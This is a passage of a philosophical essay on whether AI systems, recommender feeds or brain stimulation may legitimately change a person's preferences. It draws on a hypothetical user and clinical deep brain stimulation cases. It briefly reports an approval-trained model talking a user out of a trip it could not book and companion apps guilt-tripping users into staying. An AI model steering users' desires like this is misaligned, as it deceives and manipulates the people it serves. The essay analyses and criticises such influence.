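Critics of Frankfurt asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. Ana could doubt it too, and would then need a third-order desire to back it up, and so on without end. Frankfurt revised his answer several times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, an absence of restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction stops the regress because someone who feels no urge to change anything doesn't need a further desire to back that up. But it is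 a bad test of a system designed to remove restlessness. In the stimulation version, the current that weakened Ana's ambition may also have removed the unease that would have let her notice something was missing.

The other well-known objection is that a skilled enough neurosurgeon could implant the endorsement too, by giving someone a new desire together with the wish to be moved by it. Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gives a person a whole new character, that person is responsible for what he then does with it. This is less strange than it sounds, because a desire can be someone's own even if nobody had the right to give it to her. If kidnappers bring up a child speaking French, it becomes her language and she may love it all her life, even though the kidnapping was a crime.

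Ana's later endorsement can therefore show that the calm is now hers, but not that the company did nothing wrong. A refusal to endorse it would be more informative, because hardly anyone would defend a change that left her calm but wishing she weren't.

### What would a better-informed Ana want?

If Ana's actual approval is too easy to produce, her approval under better conditions might be more reliable. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton developed a related account of what is good for a person, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes its central passage. Railton imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has full information about himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. What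 is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were going to be in A's actual situation. A+ chooses for A rather than for himself, which matters because their needs differ. For example, A+ would want A to carry a map, even though A+ knows the way and doesn't need one.

Ana+ would know how the promotion would turn out and what the calm life would be like. She might tell Ana to go after the job, or advise against it because she knows it would make Ana ill. Her advice also depends on which Ana the procedure starts from. An Ana+ built from the anxious woman on the first day and one built from the contented woman three months later would know all the same facts, but they might have different priorities. If they disagree, we still have to decide which self should count.

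Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. A+ has to compare all the lives open to A, and a description cannot always convey what it is like to live one of them. If A+ lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how he experiences the later ones. Ana+ would come to the calm life remembering years of ambition, whereas later Ana lives it as someone who no longer feels ambitious. If A+ instead forgets each life before starting the next, he will experience each one properly, but he will also judge each by its own standards. Restoring all his memories at the end adds one more point of view, and it is unclear why that one should take priority over the others.

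Defenders can reply that a rough comparison is enough. People compare holidays they took ten years apart tolerably well. Perhaps some pairs of lives can't be ranked at all, and a good theory should allow for that. Besides, Ana needed one more fact rather than a survey of every possible life. She didn't know that the calm might take away her ambition, and somebody could have told her in a minute if anyone had known.

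Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. The full proposal is that a superintelligent AI should do what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that this is a target for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it.

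Ana's assistant could borrow Yudkowsky's notion of *distance*, though he didn't design it for that use. An extrapolation is short if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium if she would agree only after long education and argument, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human helping another human should stop at short distances. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Ana's objection to losing her ambition is a short-distance extrapolation, because she would have objected as soon as someone mentioned the risk. The claim that a wiser Ana would realize careers don't matter is medium at best, and a company shouldn't act on it. Yudkowsky also thinks that distant extrapolations should count much more as warnings against an action than as reasons to take one.

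Critics doubt that reflection leads to a single answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI must help it discover. The same doubt applies to one person, and Yudkowsky concedes that Fred would probably make different choices in different possible futures. *Position* (2026) objects that extrapolated wishes could license deception, because an AI would tell a benevolent lie if it concluded that idealised people would approve. The paper proposes requirements, such as honesty and accuracy, that extrapolated wishes could not override.

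A more serious problem is that the system may also shape the reflection. An assistant that helps Ana think things over supplies many of the facts and decides the order in which she hears them. The political experiments showed how far a chatbot can move opinions with facts, and that those facts may be unreliable. Yudkowsky's measure of distance works only if the explanation is neutral. A persuasive enough assistant could get Ana to agree readily to a conclusion she would never have reached by talking it over with a friend.

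Accurate information doesn't remove the problem. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Does an altruist's ideal reflection include reading it? Even if she considers it brainwashing beforehand, she will consider it insight after reading it. In another example, closer to Ana's case, people who spend time in a machine that induces bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good, and someone who currently cares about other things learns that she would too.

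Carlsmith considers treating an influence as suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. A speaker who could convince Ana of anything is a poor guide to what she should value. But people grow attached to whichever town they grew up in, which seems harmless, and some harmful ideas work because of their content. It is circular to define good reflection as whatever the ideal self would approve of, since we need that definition to identify the ideal self. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority only if the actual person chooses to give it to them.

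Ana could make that choice before the treatment starts. She might pick a friend to think it over with, or ask someone with no stake to make the case against it. The company's prediction of what she would want on reflection is worth much less, because the company may only be predicting the effect of its own arguments.

### How did the change come about?

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. If people with few options have learned to want little, satisfying their wants is a poor measure of how well a society treats them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) raises the same problem for AI systems trained on people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on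 how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, risk and speaking up for themselves.

Suppose Ana's firm rarely promotes women. She would be calmer if she expected less, so an assistant trained to keep her calm could learn to lower her expectations. One of the models trained on simulated approval did something similar. It talked a user out of a trip when it could not complete the booking. In both cases a machine does the persuading, whereas the fox in the fable of the sour grapes persuaded itself.

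But adjusting to one's limits is often wise. A man of forty-five who stops longing to play professional football is better off. Elster therefore distinguished adaptive preferences, like those of the fox that belittles the grapes it can't reach, from *character planning*, in which people deliberately work on their own desires and learn to value what is within reach. Adaptive preferences also tend to reverse when the options change, unlike preferences learned from experience.

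This suggests a check on the feed version. The company could restore Ana's ordinary feed for a month, remind her that the job is still open, and see whether she wants it. If she does, the altered feed was probably suppressing the wish. If she doesn't, the check can't show whether she learned something about herself or the feed changed her permanently.

John Christman made the history of a desire part of a general account of autonomy. In a 1991 paper he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and of influences that disable reflection, such as hypnosis. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes historical accounts like this one as a response to the regress that troubled Frankfurt, because they appeal to how a desire arose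 rather than to ever higher desires.

In the coaching version, Ana could notice her ambition weakening as she talked about it, and she carried on. In the feed version, she couldn't attend to the process because nobody had told her about it, and she would have resisted if they had. The stimulation version is harder to judge because she knew about the device but had no train of thought to examine, only a wish that grew a little weaker each week.

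Christman's condition depends on the judgement of the person looking back, whom the process has already changed. If the company shows later Ana how it changed her feed, she may not object, because she is now calm and few things bother her. Christman's exclusion of influences that disable reflection should cover this, but it is hard to say whether calm disables her reflection or improves it, since anxiety can distort judgement too. Showing her the process in the second or third week, when she has changed only slightly, would partly solve this. If she objects then but not in the twelfth week, her later indifference is only weak evidence that the process was acceptable.

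For Ammann, a change of mind is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself and the better she can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system supplies a stream of videos about it. Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's. Ammann finds Finley's case unclear. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to change, and recommendation systems can exploit compulsive habits.

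One objection to Ammann's view is that people can't reverse some worthwhile changes halfway, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that the criterion will rule out some good changes but thinks abandoning it would risk much worse. The criterion also has the earlier problem with off switches, because Ana has no reason to use one once she is content.

### Did anyone manipulate her?

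Elsa's case looks bad largely because the cult manipulated her, so perhaps a change is legitimate as long as nobody manipulates the person. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, describes three main approaches. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Others think it tricks her into a mistake, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or attention to the wrong thing. A third group thinks it pressures her by attaching a penalty to refusal, though one too mild to count as coercion.

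*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a version of the trickery view for digital systems. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. For each account, the table gives a case that fits it, a case that is difficult for it, and what it implies about a stimulator that Ana openly asked for.

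| Account | Suits | Has trouble with | Ana's stimulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine | Graphic warnings about smoking, which work on feelings but seem fair | Manipulative |
| Trickery | Iago deceiving Othello | Nagging and open peer pressure | Not manipulative |
| Pressure | Emotional blackmail | Pure misdirection, with no cost for refusing | Not manipulative |
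| Hidden influence | A feed that someone secretly rearranges | Guilt trips that the target sees through | Not manipulative |

Susser and colleagues reply that they suspect most open guilt trips are attempts at covert influence that failed to stay hidden. On this view, making people feel guilty about saying goodbye to a companion app was attempted manipulation, and it succeeded only with users who didn't realise what was happening.

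The feed version of Ana's case is also illegitimate on the hidden-influence account. The company might answthat some influence is inevitable because a feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but Jones still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

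The accounts differ on stimulation because an electric current gives Ana no reasons, yet nobody lied to her, pressured her or hid the device. Calling this manipulation seems wrong, since a dentist's anaesthetic also bypasses the patient's reasoning and nobody thinks the dentist is manipulating the patient. Defenders of the bypassing view could instead ask whether Ana reasoned about deciding to have the treatment. She reasoned about becoming calm but never considered giving up her ambition, so by that test the change would be only partly acceptable.

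Two recent books try to explain what different kinds of manipulation have in common. Noggle (2025) argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or, in cases of pressure, a choice against the person's better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition will fit and thinks that influences are manipulative to the extent that they resemble clear examples, in which one person operates another like a machine. The stimulator resembles these examples in that it acts directly on Ana's brain, but it is transparent and does what she asked.

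Most of these accounts require the manipulator to intend something, so they are hard to apply to a trained system, where the influence incentives described earlier need no intention. Michael Klenk's account works better here. On his view, manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the method reveals reasons for them to think, feel or act that way. A company that trains an assistant on approval, and never checks how the assistant gets it, would fit this description even if nobody meant any harm.

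However, a change can be illegitimate even if nobody was manipulated. On most of these accounts, nobody manipulated Ana in the stimulation version, and she still lost something she would have fought to keep. Manipulation also doesn't always make a change wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. An honest method would have been better, but many people would forgive the friend.

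*Autonomy and online manipulation*, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock's reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a claim that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence of that effect. Proof that Ana's feed was rigged would show that the company wronged her, but how much autonomy she lost, if any, would still need to be measured.

### Was it good for her?

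Each of these tests depends on what Ana thinks, would think or had a chance to think about. But some changes seem good or bad for people whatever they come to think. If a treatment left a mother unable to love her children, she would have lost something important even if she were content. Philosophers who hold *objective list* theories of wellbeing count things such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and health as good for a person whether or not she wants them. Hedonists count only pleasure and suffering, but they too can conclude that someone is wrong about what is good for her.

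A hedonist would probably say that Ana is better off calm. On an objective-list theory, she has gained sleep and perhaps time for her friends but lost some chance of achievement, so the result depends on how much each item counts. The test is more useful in extreme cases. If a system made its users happy, passive and uninterested in anything but the system, they might endorse it wholeheartedly, but we could still explain what was wrong by appealing to their welfare.

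Welfare may also explain why nudging Diana to exercise seems better than converting Bob, although their scores were identical. Part of the difference is surely that exercise is good for people. Those who run schools and public health campaigns already reason this way.

The obvious complaint is paternalism, interfering with someone for her own good without her agreement. People disagree about what belongs on the list. Some religious traditions treat worldly ambition as something to overcome, while Ana's manager may think it is the best thing about her. A company would also be tempted to decide that whatever keeps customers using its product is good for them. Even well-meaning helpers make mistakes, and Yudkowsky warns that humans are too ready to meddle in other people's lives and too bad at predicting what those people would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support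 human flourishing, tries to avoid imposing one ideal by allowing for many people and organisations with different goals.

The complaint is much stronger against some uses of the test than others. Ana's sister can think that giving up the promotion is a mistake, and say so, without interfering. A system could likewise treat a probable loss of welfare as a reason to warn Ana, ask her again, or refuse to go on calming her. Refusing a competent adult what she asks for can be paternalistic too, but it leaves her as she is and free to look elsewhere. It is much harder to justify a system that changes what she wants because it has decided she would be better off wanting something else.

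### The three versions compared

The endorsement and welfare tests depend on where Ana ends up, and so does the idealised preference test unless the ideal Ana also cares how she got there. She ends up in the same place in all three versions, so these tests do little to distinguish honest coaching from a rigged feed. The history and manipulation tests do distinguish them, but a change could pass both and still ruin her life. Any reasonable assessment therefore has to consider both the result and how it came about. The verdicts in the table assume that the coach was honest and that Ana's doctors didn't know about the effect on her ambition.

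| Test | Coaching | Covert feed changes | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Passes after three months, though she would have refused at the start | The same | The same, but the treatment may have removed the unease that would count against it |
| Idealised preference | Uncertain: it depends which Ana is idealised and who guides her reflection | Uncertain, and fails if the ideal Ana objects to secrecy | Uncertain, though she would have wanted a warning |
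| History | Passes if she could see her ambition fading and was able to stop | Fails: she couldn't see the process and would have resisted it | Doubtful: she chose the device but couldn't follow its effect on her ambition |
| Absence of manipulation | Passes | Fails as hidden influence, and probably as trickery | Fails only on the bypassing view |
| Welfare | Depends on the value of the calm compared with the ambition | The same | The same, with medical risks to subtract |

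## What happened when doctors could adjust a patient's mood electrically?

Of the three versions of Ana's case, the one with the stimulator is closest to something doctors have already done. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in patients' brains for decades, mostly to treat tremor and stiffness, and some patients have afterwards had a different mood, a stronger sex drive or less interest in things they used to enjoy. Their doctors knew how much current they were giving and could change it within minutes, so they had to decide whether to follow what a patient wanted with the current on or what he wanted with it off.

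### How the device works

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in a brain region chosen for the patient's illness and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin, usually just below the collarbone. A clinician sets the strength, length and frequency of the pulses and adjusts them at later visits based on what the patient reports. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025) describes a newer view that the current disrupts abnormal rhythms across whole circuits and, over time, also alters the connections between neurons. Researchers used to think it worked by silencing faulty tissue.

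A closed-loop device makes some of the adjustments itself. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known psychiatric example. The patient was a 36-year-old woman whose depression had not responded to other treatments. To find a signal that followed her mood, the team placed temporary electrodes in five regions on each side of her brain and recorded its activity while she recalled events from her life, watched films and used social media. Fast electrical activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, was enough to tell her worse states from her better ones about 77% of the time.

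They then implanted a permanent device that recorded from the amygdala and stimulated the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. When amygdala activity indicated a bad state, the device delivered a six-second burst of weak current and went back to recording. According to Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues (2025), in *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, her depression went into remission, meaning a score below 10 on a clinician-rated scale that runs to 60.

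The device measured her mood only approximately. Its detections were 87% predictive of the severity of her symptoms and accounted for about 59% of the variation in her own depression ratings. Doctors also couldn't assume that the same signal would work for someone else. In a 51-year-old man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), another team found that fast activity in a different region was lower when his depression was worse. To build such a device, a team has to ask each patient many times how they feel and look for a signal that matches the answers.

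One recovery is also weak evidence for a treatment. The woman had volunteered, she may sometimes have felt the stimulation, and the clinicians who assessed her sometimes knew the settings. Langbein and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2024 and found only five studies of this kind in psychiatry, with one to five patients each.

### The evidence in 2026

Ordinary stimulation, without a closed loop, has a longer but mixed record in treating depression. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers stopped two controlled trials early because real stimulation did no better than sham stimulation, in which the patient has the implant but receives no current. In the larger trial, BROADEN, 20% of patients receiving real stimulation had responded after six months, compared with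 17% of those receiving sham stimulation.

These results may be partly due to how little time the doctors had to find good settings for each patient. A Dutch team led by Isidoor Bergfeld spent up to a year adjusting the settings before it compared real with sham stimulation. Ten of its 25 patients responded, and those who entered the comparison were less depressed with the current on. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* reports that eight patients counted as responders about two years after surgery, which is 44% of the 18 who completed the follow-up and 32% of the 25 who had the operation.

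The neuropsychiatrist Valerie Voon and colleagues in Shanghai have since treated 26 patients, chosen from 524 candidates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, report that 13 of them responded and that nine of those went into remission. These figures come from a period when everyone knew the stimulator was on. The patients later had two weeks of real and two weeks of sham stimulation in random order, but the team left those results for a separate paper. Fitzgerald, Hoy and colleagues (2024), in *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation*, had not shown a reliable benefit from stimulating the same region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis.

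Even a good result from this sort of comparison wouldn't show how the patients would have been if they had never had the implant, which is what the no-influence baseline requires. They had lived with stimulation for at least six months before the sham period began, so if they did worse without it, the treatment might have been helping them, or their brains might have adapted to the current and reacted badly when it stopped.

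Some other studies are more encouraging. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled analysis of 172 patients whose depression improved over five years, and a multicentre trial of more precise targeting is under way. It also reports a preliminary finding that stimulation connected to a certain circuit relieved severely depressed patients but was associated with new depression in patients who had none. This should worry anyone who wants to offer stimulation to healthy people. The table shows which uses are established.

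| Condition | Fixed stimulation | Closed-loop stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Approved in the US in 2002 | Approved, and in clinical use since 2025 |
| Epilepsy | Approved in the US | In clinical use |
| OCD | Allowed in the US under a humanitarian exemption, which requires probable benefit rather than proof that the treatment works | Experimental, in a few patients |
| Depression | Experimental | Experimental, in very few patients |

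### Two patients and their settings

Leentjens and colleagues described the Dutch case in 2004. A 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease had a stimulator in the subthalamic nucleus, a brain region often targeted to treat movement problems. It helped him move but also made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and mood-stabilising drugs did not help. When his doctors turned the stimulation down, his judgement and insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. They could find no setting that controlled those symptoms without making him manic.

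He could leave the stimulator off and live in a nursing home, mentally competent but severely disabled. Or he could leave it on and be able to move about and look after himself, but live in a psychiatric institution because of the mania. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, because he could understand what was at stake only then. He chose to have it on, and they arranged for him to be committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

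So the patient decided, and his doctors acted on the decision because he was competent when he made it. They gave priority to the state in which he could understand the facts and reason about them, and their reason for doing so didn't depend on which answer they preferred. They didn't weigh his preferences in one state against those in the other, or ask which state would make him happier. He also knew more about his options than most people who face a transformative choice, because he had already lived in both states. Whether a competent person can consent to his own later incompetence is a separate question, but nobody had hidden the drawbacks from him.

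In the second case the doctor refused. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a 33-year-old German man who had a stimulator in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, for OCD and severe anxiety. A neurologist tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety on ten-point scales. At one volt he rated his happiness at two and his anxiety at eight. At four volts his happiness reached ten and his anxiety disappeared. At five volts the feeling was almost more than he could control, and his anxiety came back. They agreed on three volts, at which he felt roughly normal.

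The next day, he asked the neurologist to turn it up before he went home. He explained that he was well but would like to be a little happier over the coming weeks. The neurologist declined, and the patient accepted this and agreed to return for check-ups. Synofzik and colleagues defended the refusal, arguing that doctors have no duty to go beyond a therapeutic level just because a patient asks them to. They were also concerned that lasting euphoria could impair his judgement or leave him less able to respond to good and bad events.

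The patient made his request at three volts, when he felt normal, and he seems to have been competent, so it is hard to justify the refusal by saying that the device had corrupted his request. A better argument is that medicine is for treating illness. His doctors had implanted the device to treat anxiety and compulsions, which were under control, and more current would have added risk without treating anything. But that argument doesn't show that more happiness would have been bad for him, and it is of little use to a company whose customers aren't ill. A doctor can stop once the disorder is under control, but Ana was only anxious about her job, so her case had no clear stopping point.

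### The argument about the true self

Some people with stimulators say they no longer recognise themselves, while others say they have regained the self that illness took away. Philosophers debate whether stimulation threatens *authenticity*, the degree to which a trait, desire or choice is the person's own.

Felicitas Kraemer used the Dutch case in *Authenticity or Autonomy?* (2013) to show that a person can have autonomy without authenticity, or the reverse, though people usually want both. With the stimulator off, the man was autonomous because he could reason and decide, but in Kraemer's interpretation he was estranged from himself. With it on, he felt authentic but could no longer decide competently. His choice therefore traded autonomy for authenticity. A plainer explanation is that he wanted to get out of bed. Kraemer's distinction is still useful, because a person can evidently feel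 like themselves and be unable to run their own life.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, wanted a test of authenticity that didn't rest on feelings. They define the true self as the set of a person's values and rational beliefs that fit together. A person can change radically and remain authentic, but only if the change makes sense to her in light of other values she held before and still holds. Their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him to give up his miserliness by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already cared about avoiding.

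On this view, the source of a change matters, but a change made by electrodes can still be authentic. A woman with anorexia may accept stimulation because she wants her desire for thinness to weaken. If it works, she can understand the change as something she sought, even if she can't explain what the current did. By the same reasoning, Ana's calm would be authentic, since she asked for it. The loss of her ambition would be authentic only if something else she had valued all along explained it, and in the stimulation version of her case, nothing does.

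Pugh and colleagues also distinguish changes in traits from changes in values. A 70-year-old man whose stimulator treated his Parkinson's disease began to demand sex from his partner. Between episodes he was "back to his normal self" and distressed by urges he couldn't control. His values were intact, so he could judge whether relief from Parkinson's was worth this side effect. By contrast, if stimulation makes a patient apathetic, she may say she wants to continue simply because she no longer cares what she is losing. Pugh and colleagues would give her preference much less weight, especially if she says something different with the stimulator off.

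Apathy doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, though. Someone can lose the motivation to do her work without a change in her values, if she still believes the work matters. We would have to ask Ana whether she still thinks the promotion is worth having, as well as whether she wants it, before deciding which kind of change she had undergone.

Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill (2016) had argued that history matters less than this. On their account, a person's true self depends on how she is at a given time. Someone who has had OCD for twenty years would stay truer to her life story by keeping her compulsions, but most people would think that her real self is better off without them. They add that a radical change may let a person express her true self more fully.

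Pugh and colleagues agree with much of this but object that, if only present values count, there is nothing to check them against when they are themselves in doubt. The endorsement test had the same difficulty with the later Ana. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest assuming that, when a patient's values differ between states, the true self is the one whose values fall within the range most people regard as reasonable. But this makes other people's opinions the measure of who someone is. Pugh and colleagues fear that doctors would end up doing what they thought best for the patient and calling it respect for autonomy. Psychologists have found that people tend to regard whatever they consider good in a person as part of her true self, which makes the danger greater. Ana's ambitious manager and her relaxed sister would probably disagree about which Ana was the true one.

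Frederic Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2018 that this discussion had gone further than the evidence supported. They argued that philosophers kept returning to a small number of reports and often assumed that stimulation had caused changes that might have come from the illness or from the difficulty of adjusting to life without it. Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera replied that the number of cases isn't all that matters. In a later paper with a third author, they added that the rare dramatic cases are a poor guide to the common ones, because a patient who becomes manic raises different problems from one who has to get used to being well.

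It is hard to tell how common personality change is because the usual tools are too coarse. In one study of 27 people with Parkinson's disease, interviews revealed important changes that standard personality scales had missed. Sremic and colleagues note that families often see such changes more clearly than patients do. Gilbert and colleagues may be right that the literature exaggerates the problem, but a trial that relies on questionnaires could just as easily miss it.

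Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, tried to reconcile the parties by showing that many of them were answering different questions. When a wife says that her husband is a different person, she is more likely to mean that his *narrative* identity has changed, which consists of the traits, values and history that make him who he is. She rarely means that the man she married has ceased to exist, which would be a loss of *numerical* identity, and stimulation almost never threatens that. Theories of authenticity also differ in whether they consider what has changed or how it changed. On any of these theories, a change in someone's personality doesn't by itself imply that the change is inauthentic.

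These clearer definitions support Pugh's proposal that researchers interview patients, carers and relatives before surgery and repeatedly afterwards, asking about the values behind patients' verdicts as well as whether they like the result. But the definitions don't resolve the hardest problem, which arises when a patient wants to continue treatment with the stimulator on and to stop with it off. Pugh concedes that existing medical ethics may not settle which decision doctors should respect. This conflict may be rare, since the limited evidence from people treated for OCD suggests that their basic values usually stay the same.

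### Who wants to hold the controls?

In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) questioned 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again three and six months later. The patients' desire to control the device's settings declined, although the team had expected it to grow with experience. Over the same period, their sense of control over their lives increased. The two changes were only loosely correlated (−0.31), and neither was related to how much the patients' movement had improved.

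Merner and colleagues analysed full sets of interviews with 39 of the patients. Before surgery, 54% gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings, and six months afterwards 77% did. The share who gave reasons for wanting control fell from 49% to 31%. Some patients gave reasons for both. Many said they trusted the clinical team and didn't want to do themselves harm.

That was probably reasonable delegation. Apathy is another possible explanation, because nearly all of these patients had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, where stimulation sometimes causes it, and Merner and colleagues didn't report a measure of it. But 92% of patients at six months described ways in which they felt in charge of themselves, up from 62% before surgery, which counts against apathy. The patients' understanding of control also changed. Several had said beforehand that being able to switch the device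 on and off gave them no control, but by the end they thought the same switch put them in charge. If a company asked its users every few months whether they had enough control, their satisfaction could rise in the same way without the company having given them any more control.

Closed-loop devices leave patients with fewer decisions to make. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers, nearly all of whom were working on such devices. About two thirds raised concerns about automatic adjustment. One imagined a patient with OCD who is having a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. Her device mistakes her happiness for hypomania, a mild form of mania, and corrects it, so her symptoms return during the celebrations. This kind of error is already known. In a small study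 of binge eating, the brain signal that preceded a loss of control also appeared during normal sleep.

Another researcher asked who decides what counts as normal. With tremor the answer is easy, because nobody wants to shake. With mood, or the time a person spends thinking about cleanliness, someone has to choose a set point, and brain measurements can't determine what it should be. The researchers also disagreed about how much control patients should have. In some trials patients can switch from automatic to ordinary stimulation whenever they like, and one researcher suggested that the device could announce an adjustment and let the patient refuse it. But several researchers were reluctant to let patients turn up a current in the brain's reward system, for the reason the German patient's request illustrates. Others didn't want doctors to have unlimited access either.

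These devices can already affect a person's disposition while she is deciding. Fleeting and colleagues describe an experiment by Voon's team in which nine people with Parkinson's disease played a gambling card game. Whenever a certain brain rhythm rose well above its resting level, the system gave one second of stimulation, and the players became more risk-averse than they were without it. Nobody could ask for consent before each stimulation, so at most the players could have agreed in advance to the rule the system followed.

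### What carries over to AI

The German patient's ratings show the risk of training a system on how good its users feel. At four volts he scored the maximum for happiness and had no anxiety, yet he and his neurologist settled on three. Symptom scores can also mislead, though less obviously. Voon's patients improved by about ten points on a standard depression scale, but their capacity for interest and pleasure improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. A doctor who looked only at the depression score would overestimate their recovery. Similarly, a developer who judged Ana's assistant only by her anxiety score would miss her loss of ambition.

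A developer who leaves the set point to the system is also choosing one. If an assistant learns to soothe people until they give high ratings, the company has chosen the level of calm at which ratings peak, even if nobody discussed it. In a clinic, at least, a named person sets the threshold, and the patient can argue with them.

Stopping the stimulation doesn't restore the patient's earlier situation. When the Dutch man's doctors turned down the current, his judgement came back, but he still had his debts. A person may also have left a job or a marriage while the device was on, and some changes in the brain may outlast the current. Stopping can also cause harm. Fleeting and colleagues report that people who benefit from an experimental implant can lose it after the trial, because insurers won't pay for a new battery or the manufacturer has gone out of business, and their illness may then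 return. Losing a companion app is much less serious, but it would presumably still hurt the users who grew sadder each week at the thought of losing their chatbot.

The comparison with chatbots has limits. People with implants are usually severely ill and have tried other treatments, so they have strong reasons to accept a risk to their personality. They undergo surgery, so they know they are being treated, and a clinical team follows them afterwards. The think tank estimates that surgeons have implanted about 300,000 stimulators, whereas ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. The trials of chatbots found no effect as fast or as strong as the mania a stimulator can cause. The risk from conversation is that a small effect, or a large effect on a few people, goes unnoticed among so many users.

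Conversation also works through a person's thinking, at least in part. In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that people who change because of an electric current may come to see their feelings as mere biochemistry, which can make those feelings lose their personal significance. Someone who changes through talk can usually explain why, and the reasons fit into her life story. This is normally an advantage, but it could also make a bad influence harder to detect. A patient whose ambition fades after an operation has an obvious reason to suspect the operation, whereas Ana, after three months with a persuasive assistant, would have a sensible-sounding explanation of why the promotion never really mattered.

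The Dutch doctors could also turn off the current and ask the patient, who was competent without it, what he wanted. For Ana, the nearest substitute is a record of what she said she cared about before the conversations began.

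## What did the dispute over mood-altering drugs establish?

The Dutch doctors relied on what their patient told them while the current was off. A case from American psychiatry in the late 1980s suggests that stopping a treatment doesn't always return a patient to the way she judged things before it began. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer called the patient Tess in *Listening to Prozac* (1993).

Tess was the eldest of ten children in a poor and violent home. She raised her siblings after her father died and later became a successful manager. In her early thirties, after several affairs with abusive married men, she became depressed. Kramer first gave her imipramine, an older antidepressant, and a month later she was sleeping and eating normally. "I am myself again," she told him. He suspected she was still partly ill, because union negotiations upset her more than they used to and she sobbed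 whenever he asked about her last lover. So he tried Prozac, which had just come on the market.

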